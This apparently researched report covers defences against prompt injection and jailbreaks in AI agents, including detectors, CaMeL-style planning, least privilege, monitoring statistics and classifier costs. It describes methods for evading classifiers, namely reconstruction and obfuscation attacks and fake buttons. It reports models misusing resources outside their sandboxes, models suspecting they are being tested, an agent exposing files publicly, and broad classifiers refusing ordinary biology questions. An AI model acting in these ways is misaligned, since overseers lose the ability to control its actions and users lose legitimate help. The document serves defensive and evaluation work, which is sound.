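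The test setup can also inflate a detector's score. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of 100 disguised requests when it received them as an attacker would send them. It blocked 98 when the researchers gave it the original request behind each disguised one, which no deployed detector has. A buyer who sees a figure of 98% or 99% should ask what the detector received and whether the count includes the model's own refusals.

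These were requests for harmful content rather than injected instructions, but a text-only detector would miss an injection in a picture for the same reason.

### What the system cards report

A system card is an AI lab's description of a model and its safety tests. For injections, the most useful figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to do what the attacker wants. The rate depends on the model's own resistance and any safeguards around it. The table shows results for Claude models that browse the web or operate a computer.

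| Model and setting | Attempts | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | 17.8% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 1 | 0.4% | Not given |

The rows aren't directly comparable. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured the share of all attacks that succeeded. The Opus 4.6 figures, from VentureBeat, are the chance of a breach within a given number of attempts. The Mythos Preview figure comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results.

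Safeguards differ in how much they help. An earlier set of safeguards reduced the attack success rate on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved set reduced it to 1.4%. Attack success also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards, but did much worse when it operated a graphical interface.

Opus 5 has the most encouraging result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards. But if these were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be around 2%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025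 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, which is a reason for caution about any laboratory test of these models.

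*BrowseSafe++* allows a comparison with an OpenAI model, though it tested attacks on web pages rather than on a computer's screen. Injections copied unchanged from real websites succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.5% of tasks and against Claude Sonnet 5 on 2%. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts per task, the rates rose to 65% and 31%. For attacks that had to change something beyond the agent's answer, the rates were 29% and 8%. The low rates for unchanged injections may explain why users rarely notice successful attacks, but a determined attacker could succeed much more often.

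### Why robust detection of perturbations is hard

Researchers have generally found that detectors do much worse against attackers who know about them and adapt than against a fixed set of attacks. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt very strong claims about detecting adversarial perturbations. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a sufficiently robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier, which researchers have found very hard to build.

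A system with a detector either labels a picture or rejects it as an attack. It is robust at distance ε around a clean picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects the picture. Detection seems easier than classification because the system can reject an altered picture without finding its correct label.

One can use this system to build a classifier that never rejects a picture and is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker changes a picture x by at most ε/2 to make z. When the classifier receives z, it searches all the pictures within ε/2 of z until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. The search can't fail, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x.

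The search may find some other picture, w, instead of x. But w can't be far from x either:

distance(x, w) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepted w, and w is within ε of x, so w's label must be correct. In the earlier example with ε = 8, a detector that handled every change of up to 8 brightness levels would give a classifier that handled every change of up to 4 levels. If the detector is robust for only 80% of clean pictures, the classifier is robust for at least that 80%.

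Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results would imply a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built. It is much more likely that these detectors were tested against weak attacks than that 12 teams had unknowingly solved a harder problem, though this doesn't prove the claims false.

The proof assumes the classifier has unlimited time. Searching every nearby picture would take far too long, so an efficient detector could exist even if an efficient robust classifier didn't. The proof also assumes that each picture has one correct label, that the attacker can make any change up to a fixed size, and that distances satisfy the inequality above.

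A written instruction on an invoice doesn't fit these assumptions, because it isn't a small change of the kind ε measures and the agent's task has no single correct label. The result is therefore a reason to distrust claims of near-perfect detection of perturbations, but it doesn't limit how well a detector could recognise written injections. The reasons to doubt detection of written injections are the test results and the lack of a boundary between data and instructions.

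### The dispute over relying on detection

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that designers should assume some injections will succeed and limit what those injections can do. Researchers who developed several secure agent designs agree. CrowdStrike instead presents detection as a central part of protecting agents, and Anthropic uses its safeguards to make browser agents safe enough to release. The two sides overlap, since David C also recommends monitoring and CrowdStrike also sells controls on which agents may run. They differ mainly over how much access an agent should have once a detector is in place.

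A simple calculation separates what each approach can do. The expected harm from injections is roughly

N × m × s × H

where N is the number of attempts, m is the share that the detector misses, s is the share of missed attacks that the model follows, and H is the harm from one success. Suppose an accounts agent receives 1,000 injections a year, the detector misses 1%, and the model follows 20% of those. About two attacks succeed. If each can only put a wrong date in a summary, the company may accept that. If each can transfer the month's payments to a stranger, it can't.

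Detection reduces m, training the model reduces s, and limiting the agent's access reduces H. The company can estimate H fairly well from the agent's permissions, but it can't know m for attacks that nobody has invented yet, and an attacker who learns which attacks work can raise m. This is the strongest reason to put design first, especially for agents that can do something irreversible.

There is also good evidence that detection is worth having, because models often follow injections that they can recognise. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models as agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged that injection in a separate test. A second call that only asked the model to look for an attack could have caught most of these cases, but with more false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on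 2%.

Detection also protects systems whose access the company can't reduce further. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read messages from strangers and send replies. Removing either permission would make it useless, so the company needs a way to stop a reply that reveals another customer's order.

Anthropic's documentation supports both approaches. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic explicitly states in the documentation for its managed agents that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and it tells developers to restrict network access to the destinations an agent needs. This advice can apply even when a model has a low attack success rate.

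### Limiting what the agent can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. An agent that summarises one invoice needs access to that invoice, but not to other invoices or an email tool. Without that extra access, the instruction to forward last month's invoices fails even if every detector misses it.

This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it also helps when there is no attacker. In an Anthropic evaluation called Siren, Claude models did routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs). The tasks contained no injected instructions for a detector to find. Exame reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused resources outside its permitted environment in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2.

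The drawback is that somebody has to decide which permissions each task needs. The accounts agent also answers suppliers, so the company would have to use two agents or change the agent's permissions from task to task. Legitimate work fails if the permissions are too narrow, while broad ones may allow more than the company intended. For instance, a network permission applies to a whole destination rather than to one operation there, so an agent that may download files from a storage site may also be able to upload files there.

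User confirmation requires a person to approve an agent's action before it takes effect. The accounts agent could ask the user before it sends any email, and show the recipient and the attachments. Ordinary software should generate this confirmation message from the actual tool call, because a model that has followed an injection might describe the email misleadingly.

People stop reading confirmation requests if they get too many. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests letting agents work freely inside a sandbox, so they don't need approval for every file they open. A company can then reserve confirmation for actions such as sending, paying and deleting. Confirmation also fails when the person can't tell that something is wrong. For example, an employee may well approve a payment that shows a plausible supplier name but a false bank account number.

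### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tries to put the boundary that a language model lacks into the software around the model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes it as a combination of two older ideas. One is Simon Willison's proposal to use two language models so that untrusted content can't change the agent's plan. The other is a security technique that labels data with "capabilities" that control where the data may go.

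In the invoice example, a privileged model receives the user's request but not the invoice. It writes a plan to open the invoice, extract the supplier, amount and date, and show them to the user. A quarantined model then reads the invoice and extracts those three values. It can't call any tools, so it can't carry out the hidden instruction to forward old invoices. The invoice also can't change the plan to include sending an email.

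Some tasks need untrusted data to reach a tool. If the user asks the agent to send a receipt to the address on an invoice, the privileged model can plan the email without reading the invoice, but the address has to come from the quarantined model. The software labels the address as untrusted and checks that label against a policy before sending the email. The policy might allow the address only if it is already on the company's list of suppliers, or require confirmation.

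These policies can block a harmful tool call even if the plan is corrupted. But someone has to write them, and a policy that is wrong or missing gives no protection. Planning before reading the data is also less flexible. For example, if a user asks an agent to "do whatever this email asks", CaMeL can't safely plan the task without the email's contents. Using two models adds cost and delay.

The separation doesn't make the extracted values true either. The hidden text could get the quarantined model to report a false bank account number, and the plan would display it as designed. The label would at least let the software warn the user that the number came from the invoice, or compare it with the number on file before a payment. A doctor who asks whether a scan looks healthy has no second record to check the answer against, so a false answer from the quarantined model would reach the doctor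 unchanged.

### Why screenshots make separation harder

When an agent reads an email through a tool, the software can label which text came from the sender. A screenshot combines the browser's buttons, the website's menus, an advertisement and a stranger's message in one image. The software can't easily label these parts separately, so it has to treat the whole image as untrusted. However, an agent that works from screenshots needs that image to decide where to click.

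An agent that uses websites also can't plan as easily in advance. An email tool returns a predictable kind of result, but a website may show a login page, a cookie notice or a new layout, so the agent has to choose each click based on what appeared after the last one.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. The privileged model writes the entire plan before the system examines the screen, including branches and loops for situations that might arise. A quarantined vision model then examines screenshots to determine the details the plan depends on, such as whether a page has loaded or where a button is. The system repeatedly observes the screen, verifies what it shows, and acts.

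For example, the plan for downloading an invoice might be to log in if a login page appears, dismiss any cookie notice, then find and click "Download". A message on the page telling the agent to open the user's mailbox would have no effect, because no branch of the plan does that. The agent would have to stop or make a new plan if it met a situation the privileged model hadn't anticipated.

An attacker can still influence which branch the system follows and where it clicks. For example, a fake "Download" button might lead to a malicious file while the agent appears to follow the plan perfectly. The design therefore includes a verifier that checks the vision model's answers. The system appears to search both the image and the page's code to find a button, and it aborts if the verifier flags an attack.

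This verifier is itself a kind of detector and, like other detectors, can miss an attack or stop a legitimate task. The fixed plan limits what an attacker can achieve after a miss, but a single click is still dangerous if it can make a payment or install a program. Some screens also give the verifier less to check. For example, a remote desktop may send the agent only an image, with no page code to compare it with.

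## Why is it hard to monitor a deployed model in production?

Real attacks are usually rare, so even an accurate detector can produce alerts that are nearly all false. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector:

precision = (a × TPR) / (a × TPR + h × FPR)

Here, a is the number of attacks, h is the number of harmless inputs, and TPR and FPR are the detector's true and false positive rates.

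Suppose a company's AI applications receive one million images a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector flags 99% of malicious images and 1% of harmless ones. The detector raises 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts and 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false ones a day, so about one alert in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs a minute to review each alert, a day's alerts take about 167 hours, which would occupy 21 analysts for a full eight-hour day.

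Catching more attacks would barely improve precision, because even a perfect true positive rate would add only one true alert every ten days. Improving precision substantially requires a much lower false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

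For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless image in 100,000. The best screenshot detector in the BrowseSafe++ test wrongly flagged about 6 in 100. Testing whether a detector meets the 1-in-100,000 limit would take about 300,000 harmless images, because a detector that raises no false alarms on n harmless images probably has a true false-alarm rate below 3/n (with 95% confidence). WAInjectBench had 948 harmless images, enough to show only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

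The number of alerts also doesn't reliably indicate the number of attacks. If attacks rose tenfold, from 10 to 100 a day, the daily total of alerts would increase by 89, from about 10,010 to 10,099. The number of false alerts would typically vary by about 100 from one day to the next by chance, so nobody watching the total would notice the increase in attacks.

The figure of ten malicious images is hypothetical. An agent that reads email from the public may receive many more attacks, and at 1,000 a day the same detector would have a precision of 9%.

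### What a second check changes

A company can send the images that a fast detector flags to a slower, more accurate one, and act only if the second detector flags them too. Suppose the slower detector flags 95% of the attacks it receives and 1% of the harmless images. About 9.4 true alerts and 100 false ones remain. One analyst could review them in two hours, and the two detectors together still catch 94% of the attacks.

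This calculation is optimistic because the harmless images that reach the slower detector are the ones the fast detector has already wrongly flagged. Both might wrongly flag an invoice that says "ignore our previous invoice". If the slower detector wrongly flagged 20% of these harmless images instead of 1%, 2,000 false alerts would remain and precision would be under 0.5%.

The two detectors therefore need to make different mistakes. In a study of jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on the model's activations agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also let through fewer attacks than either did alone. They chose each detector's weight using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

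A second check also makes the fast detector's false alarms less disruptive. Anthropic points out that they trigger another look at the request instead of a refusal, so the operator can set a lower threshold and catch more attacks without annoying users.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of its Constitutional Classifiers, detectors trained on examples generated from written rules about what the model may help with. The figures show what a company gives up for this kind of protection, but they don't cover injections, images or audio because the classifiers target jailbreaks.

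The first version of Constitutional Classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points (Sharma et al., 2025). The refusals were measured on 5,000 conversations, so the increase was only about 19 refusals. According to Anthropic, the latest version, Constitutional Classifiers++, adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Its refusal rate in the month-long trial described earlier was 0.05%.

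Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The table gives the compute each design uses relative to the oldest of the four, an updated form of the first version. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost | Requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
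| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

Most of the saving in the last row comes from the check that runs on every request. In the third design, that check was a small classifier, which used about a third as much compute as the larger one and sent about 10% of requests on to it. If one run of the larger classifier takes one unit of compute, 100 requests take 33 units for the small classifier and 10 for the larger one, so the small classifier accounts for 77% of the total. The probe uses almost no compute and sent on 5.5% of requests, so 100 requests take about 5.5 units instead of 43.

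The latest design refused somewhat more requests than the two before it. The increase from 0.036% to 0.050% adds 140 refusals per million requests, which seems acceptable for an eightfold saving. The security gain is less certain because the 0.5 in the last row represents one vulnerability and the 0.9 for the second design represents two, a difference that could easily be chance.

An average refusal rate can also hide a severe effect on a few users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with deliberately broad classifiers that sent most biology questions to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the evaluation company Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A company that measured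 only the overall score would miss that its biologists found the model nearly unusable.

### The time and cost of checking images and audio

Checking an image usually takes much more work than checking a short prompt. Of the detectors described earlier, CIDER added about a second per request and MirrorCheck took about 15 seconds. A service that receives one million images a day has to check about 12 a second. If each check occupies one processor, CIDER would keep about 12 processors constantly busy and MirrorCheck about 174. If half the images arrived within four hours, the service would need about three times as many processors.

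MirrorCheck would need about two processors if a fast detector screened the images first and sent it only 1% of them. But the company needs a fast detector that works on images, and Datadog's AI Guard, for instance, doesn't have one.

Delays also add up when an agent waits for each check. At 80 milliseconds each, as in CrowdStrike's sample events, the 42 checks for a task with 20 tool calls add about 3.4 seconds. If every check included a screenshot and took a second, they would add 42 seconds. Running some checks while the agent continues with harmless steps could save time.

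Audio creates a different delay because a detector can't check a whole recording until the speaker finishes. It can check earlier segments while the speaker is still talking, so that only the last segment delays the reply. But an instruction split across two segments might look harmless in each. Overlapping the segments reduces this risk but requires more computation.

Cunningham and colleagues check the model's answer in batches as the model writes it. This avoids holding back the whole answer, but the user has already received whatever came before the alert. That may be acceptable for long instructions that are useless when incomplete, but it doesn't protect a password, which can leak in a few characters.

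Cost can lead companies to skip monitoring altogether, according to participants in workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report on three such workshops, held in April and May 2025 with government officials, researchers and people from industry. They put total attendance at over 250, although the figures for the individual workshops add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme.

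This method is good for finding out what practitioners struggle with, but not how common each problem is. The study also covers monitoring in general, from service outages to effects on society, and few of its findings are specific to attacks. Its literature review ended in June 2025, before Pangea and CrowdStrike launched their AIDR products. Still, most of the difficulties that Rao and colleagues list apply directly to AIDR.

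### Attacks that nobody counts

A company can count the attacks its detector caught, but not the ones it missed. If the log shows ten confirmed attacks, there may have been ten in total or a thousand. Rao and colleagues call this lack of ground truth, or reliable labels for what each input really was, a major barrier. One paper they reviewed describes such labels as often delayed, costly or unavailable once a system is in use.

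When attacks are rare, reviewing a random sample of the traffic is unlikely to reveal the ones the detector missed. Suppose ten of a million images a day are malicious and the detector misses five. A reviewer who examines 1,000 randomly chosen images that raised no alert each day has about a 0.5% chance of finding one of the five. The reviewer would find a missed attack about once every 200 days, and could easily conclude in the meantime that the detector misses nothing.

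The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's refusal rate. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused. The two numbers are nearly equal if attacks are rare, but someone would have to examine the refused queries to know how many were real attacks.

Tests with hired attackers provide ground truth, because the tester knows that every attempt is an attack, but they find only the attacks those people think of. For the third design in the table, Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in their reward programme found a universal jailbreak, one that works on all the forbidden questions. Expert testers outside the programme found some, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

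### Changes in models, users and attacks

A detector's error rates can change after a company has measured them, even if the company changes nothing. CrowdStrike updated its malicious-prompt detector twice in March 2026, first to reduce false alarms on words such as "ignore" and then to use an ensemble of models. Lapine writes that both updates applied automatically and required no change to customers' settings, but gives no error rates from before or after either update.

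Automatic updates are probably the right choice, because attackers change their methods and many customers would be slow to install updates, but they can make changes in the number of alerts hard to interpret. If a customer's alerts fell by a third after an update, the detector might be raising fewer false alarms, attackers might have lost interest, or the new version might be missing attacks that the old one caught. The customer could tell which only by running the same test inputs before and after the update.

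The number of alerts can also fall because the vendor has changed its policy. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for Fable 5's broad biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's own tests. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of that reduction comes from better accuracy, and part comes from a decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, which the old rules restricted.

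Attackers adapted to the first Constitutional Classifiers, which checked prompts and answers separately. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a block of program code and asks the model to put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the model replaces revealing words in its answer, such as by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looks harmless to a classifier that checks it without the prompt. Anthropic responded with the second design in the table, which checks the prompt and answer together and costs 50% more to run.

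These disguises can make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. A defender can't rely on this loss for protection, because its size varied so much between the two disguises and because following an instruction to forward a file takes far less skill than answering a graduate chemistry question.

A new version of the protected model can require a new detector. A probe reads one model's activations, so Anthropic used one probe for Claude Sonnet 4 and another for Sonnet 4.5. A detector outside the model will still run with the new version, but the new version may be able to read faint text that the old one couldn't, so an attack that used to fail may now work.

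A detector's false positive rate can also change when users start sending different inputs. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of photographs and 5% of screenshots. If screenshots make up 10% of the traffic and photographs the rest, the overall false positive rate is 1.4%. If the company then launches an agent that works from screenshots and their share rises to 50%, the rate rises to 3%. For the same volume of traffic, false alerts more than double, even though the detector and the number of attacks haven't changed.

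### Legitimate agents that resemble intruders

An agent doing its job can look like an intruder because it runs commands, searches files and connects to other systems much faster than a person. It may also have the same file access and credentials as the employee who started it. CrowdStrike reports that on the devices it monitors, agents now trigger 2.5 times as many detection leads (activity worth investigating) as people do. It doesn't say how many of these leads were real attacks or how much of the activity on those devices came from agents, so the figure shows that agents create work for analysts but not that they are more dangerous than people.

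CrowdStrike also describes an agent that had to share internal project files with colleagues. It chose a public file-sharing service as the most efficient way and exposed the files to everyone, with no attacker involved. Comparing the agent's action with the user's request might not have revealed the problem, because the user had asked it to share the files. A rule that allowed sharing only to approved destinations would have stopped it.

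Security testing is the hardest case because a tester with permission to attack a company's systems takes the same steps as a criminal, such as guessing passwords and moving from one machine to another. In its rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and who authorised it. A classifier usually can't determine this from the conversation, since a criminal can also claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore blocks such requests until it has better ways to limit access to verified users.

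It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave what it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also refuses more legitimate work. A monitoring system within one company can use better evidence of authorisation than a prompt. For example, it could check whether the security team has approved a test of these machines today, from this account. The company has to keep the record of approvals where the agent can't edit it.

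### Keeping images without creating a new risk

A store of images kept for investigators is itself a target for thieves. A screenshot of one invoice may also show an open email, a colleague's name and a bank balance. A photograph can show faces, and its file may record the camera's location.

The company can't always remove personal data and keep the evidence of an attack. If it paints over a patient's name on a scan, it may also cover the hidden instruction. Removing the account name from a log may not protect the user, because, as Rao and colleagues point out, the times and details of an agent's activity can be enough to identify someone.

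Keeping only the images that raised an alert saves storage but deletes the evidence of every attack that the detector missed. At 500 kilobytes per image, it would reduce storage in the earlier example from 500 gigabytes a day to 5, but when someone discovers a fraudulent payment three weeks later, the invoice that caused it may be gone. A company could instead keep all images for a few weeks and flagged ones for longer, encrypt both, and record who opens them. How long it should keep unflagged images depends on how quickly it usually discovers fraud and on the privacy laws that apply to it.

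Anthropic has had to adjust this balance for its own customers. When it launched Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of all traffic, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false alarms. After customers complained, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. According to Anthropic, the customer also does any human review by default. Customers get more privacy, but they have to find people who can do the reviewing. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until then.

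Privacy obligations can also keep detectors from improving. A detector's vendor would benefit from examples of missed attacks, but a hospital may have no right to send it a patient's scan. The hospital could put the same hidden instruction on an invented scan and send that instead, if someone first checks that the attack still works against the same model and detector.

### AI features inside other companies' software

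Some AI systems run on a vendor's servers, where the customer cannot monitor them. For example, a sales or accounting service may add an assistant that summarises attachments. The customer uploads an invoice and receives a summary, but cannot see the prompt, the copy of the image that the model received or the tool calls. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained of being unable to see what such applications do with the customer's data.

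CrowdStrike similarly argues that the vendors of agent products such as Microsoft Copilot, Salesforce Agentforce and ServiceNow each protect their own system, while an attack may pass from one system to another. It offers its own product as the solution, but that product's collectors can capture only what the other vendors make available, as its limited coverage of Copilot Studio shows.

Monitoring becomes harder when a vendor adds an AI assistant to software that the customer approved years ago. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to check, before such features went live, whether they could monitor them. They also had no agreed answer on when an AI feature is too minor to need separate monitoring.

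Employees may also use AI services through personal accounts or devices, where the company has no collector. CrowdStrike cites a survey in which 45% of employees said they used AI tools without telling their managers or employers. For these tools and for AI features in vendors' software, the company has to rely on controls such as limiting which files the service can open and requiring approval for certain payments in a separate system. It can also ask vendors to agree by contract to provide logs and report incidents promptly. If a vendor refuses both, the company can switch the feature off, at least for documents from strangers.

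### A measurement plan

A company can't measure every error a detector makes, but it can get useful estimates before it lets the detector block anything. It should first run the detector in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without acting on it. When attacks are rare, nearly all alerts are false, so the share of images that raise an alert is a good estimate of the false positive rate. In the first example, 1.001% of images raise an alert and the false positive rate is 1%. The company can also use shadow mode to measure the delay, the computing power needed and the share of requests that a fast detector would pass on.

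The trial should last long enough to include busy and unusual periods, such as the end of a financial quarter. Anthropic's trial ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and a month with many holidays may not be typical of business use. The company should keep its other protections on during the trial, because a detector in shadow mode does not stop attacks.

Shadow mode can't show how many attacks the detector misses, so the company also needs testers to send known attacks through the normal route and count how many raise an alert. They should use test accounts whose tools can't do any damage. They should also test text, images and audio separately, because a good result for one is weak evidence of a good result for another. The test set can start with the attacks and harmless counterparts from the vendor tests described earlier, plus perturbed images.

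Small test sets give very uncertain results. If a detector catches all 20 seeded attacks of one kind, its true detection rate could be as low as 86%. If it catches 95 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 89% and 98%. These ranges apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, so testers should regularly add new attacks from published research and the company's own incidents.

People then need to review a sample of real traffic. A random sample would almost never contain an attack, so reviewers should concentrate on images that score just below the alert threshold. Suppose 20,000 images a day fall in this range, and reviewers find one attack among 1,000 of them. The best estimate is that the detector misses 20 attacks a day in this range, but because reviewers found only one, the true number could be anywhere from 1 to about 110. Several weeks of review would narrow the estimate.

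Reviewers should also examine some alerts, to learn which harmless images cause them, and a few images with very low scores, in case the detector misses a whole type of attack. They need to see the user's request and the copy of the image that the model received, but they shouldn't know which items are seeded. The seeded attacks also test the reviewers, since those who overlook a third of them are probably overlooking real attacks too.

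The company should repeat the seeded tests whenever it changes the model, the agent's instructions or tools, or the software that resizes images. It should keep one set of attacks unchanged, so that results from different dates are comparable, and update a second set. Rao and colleagues list when to re-evaluate as an open question, including whether events or the calendar should determine it. If the vendor updates the detector automatically, a company needs both scheduled and event-driven tests. It may not know when an update has happened, but a small daily test would show a sudden change in the results, and the team could then run the full set before relying on the new version to block anything.
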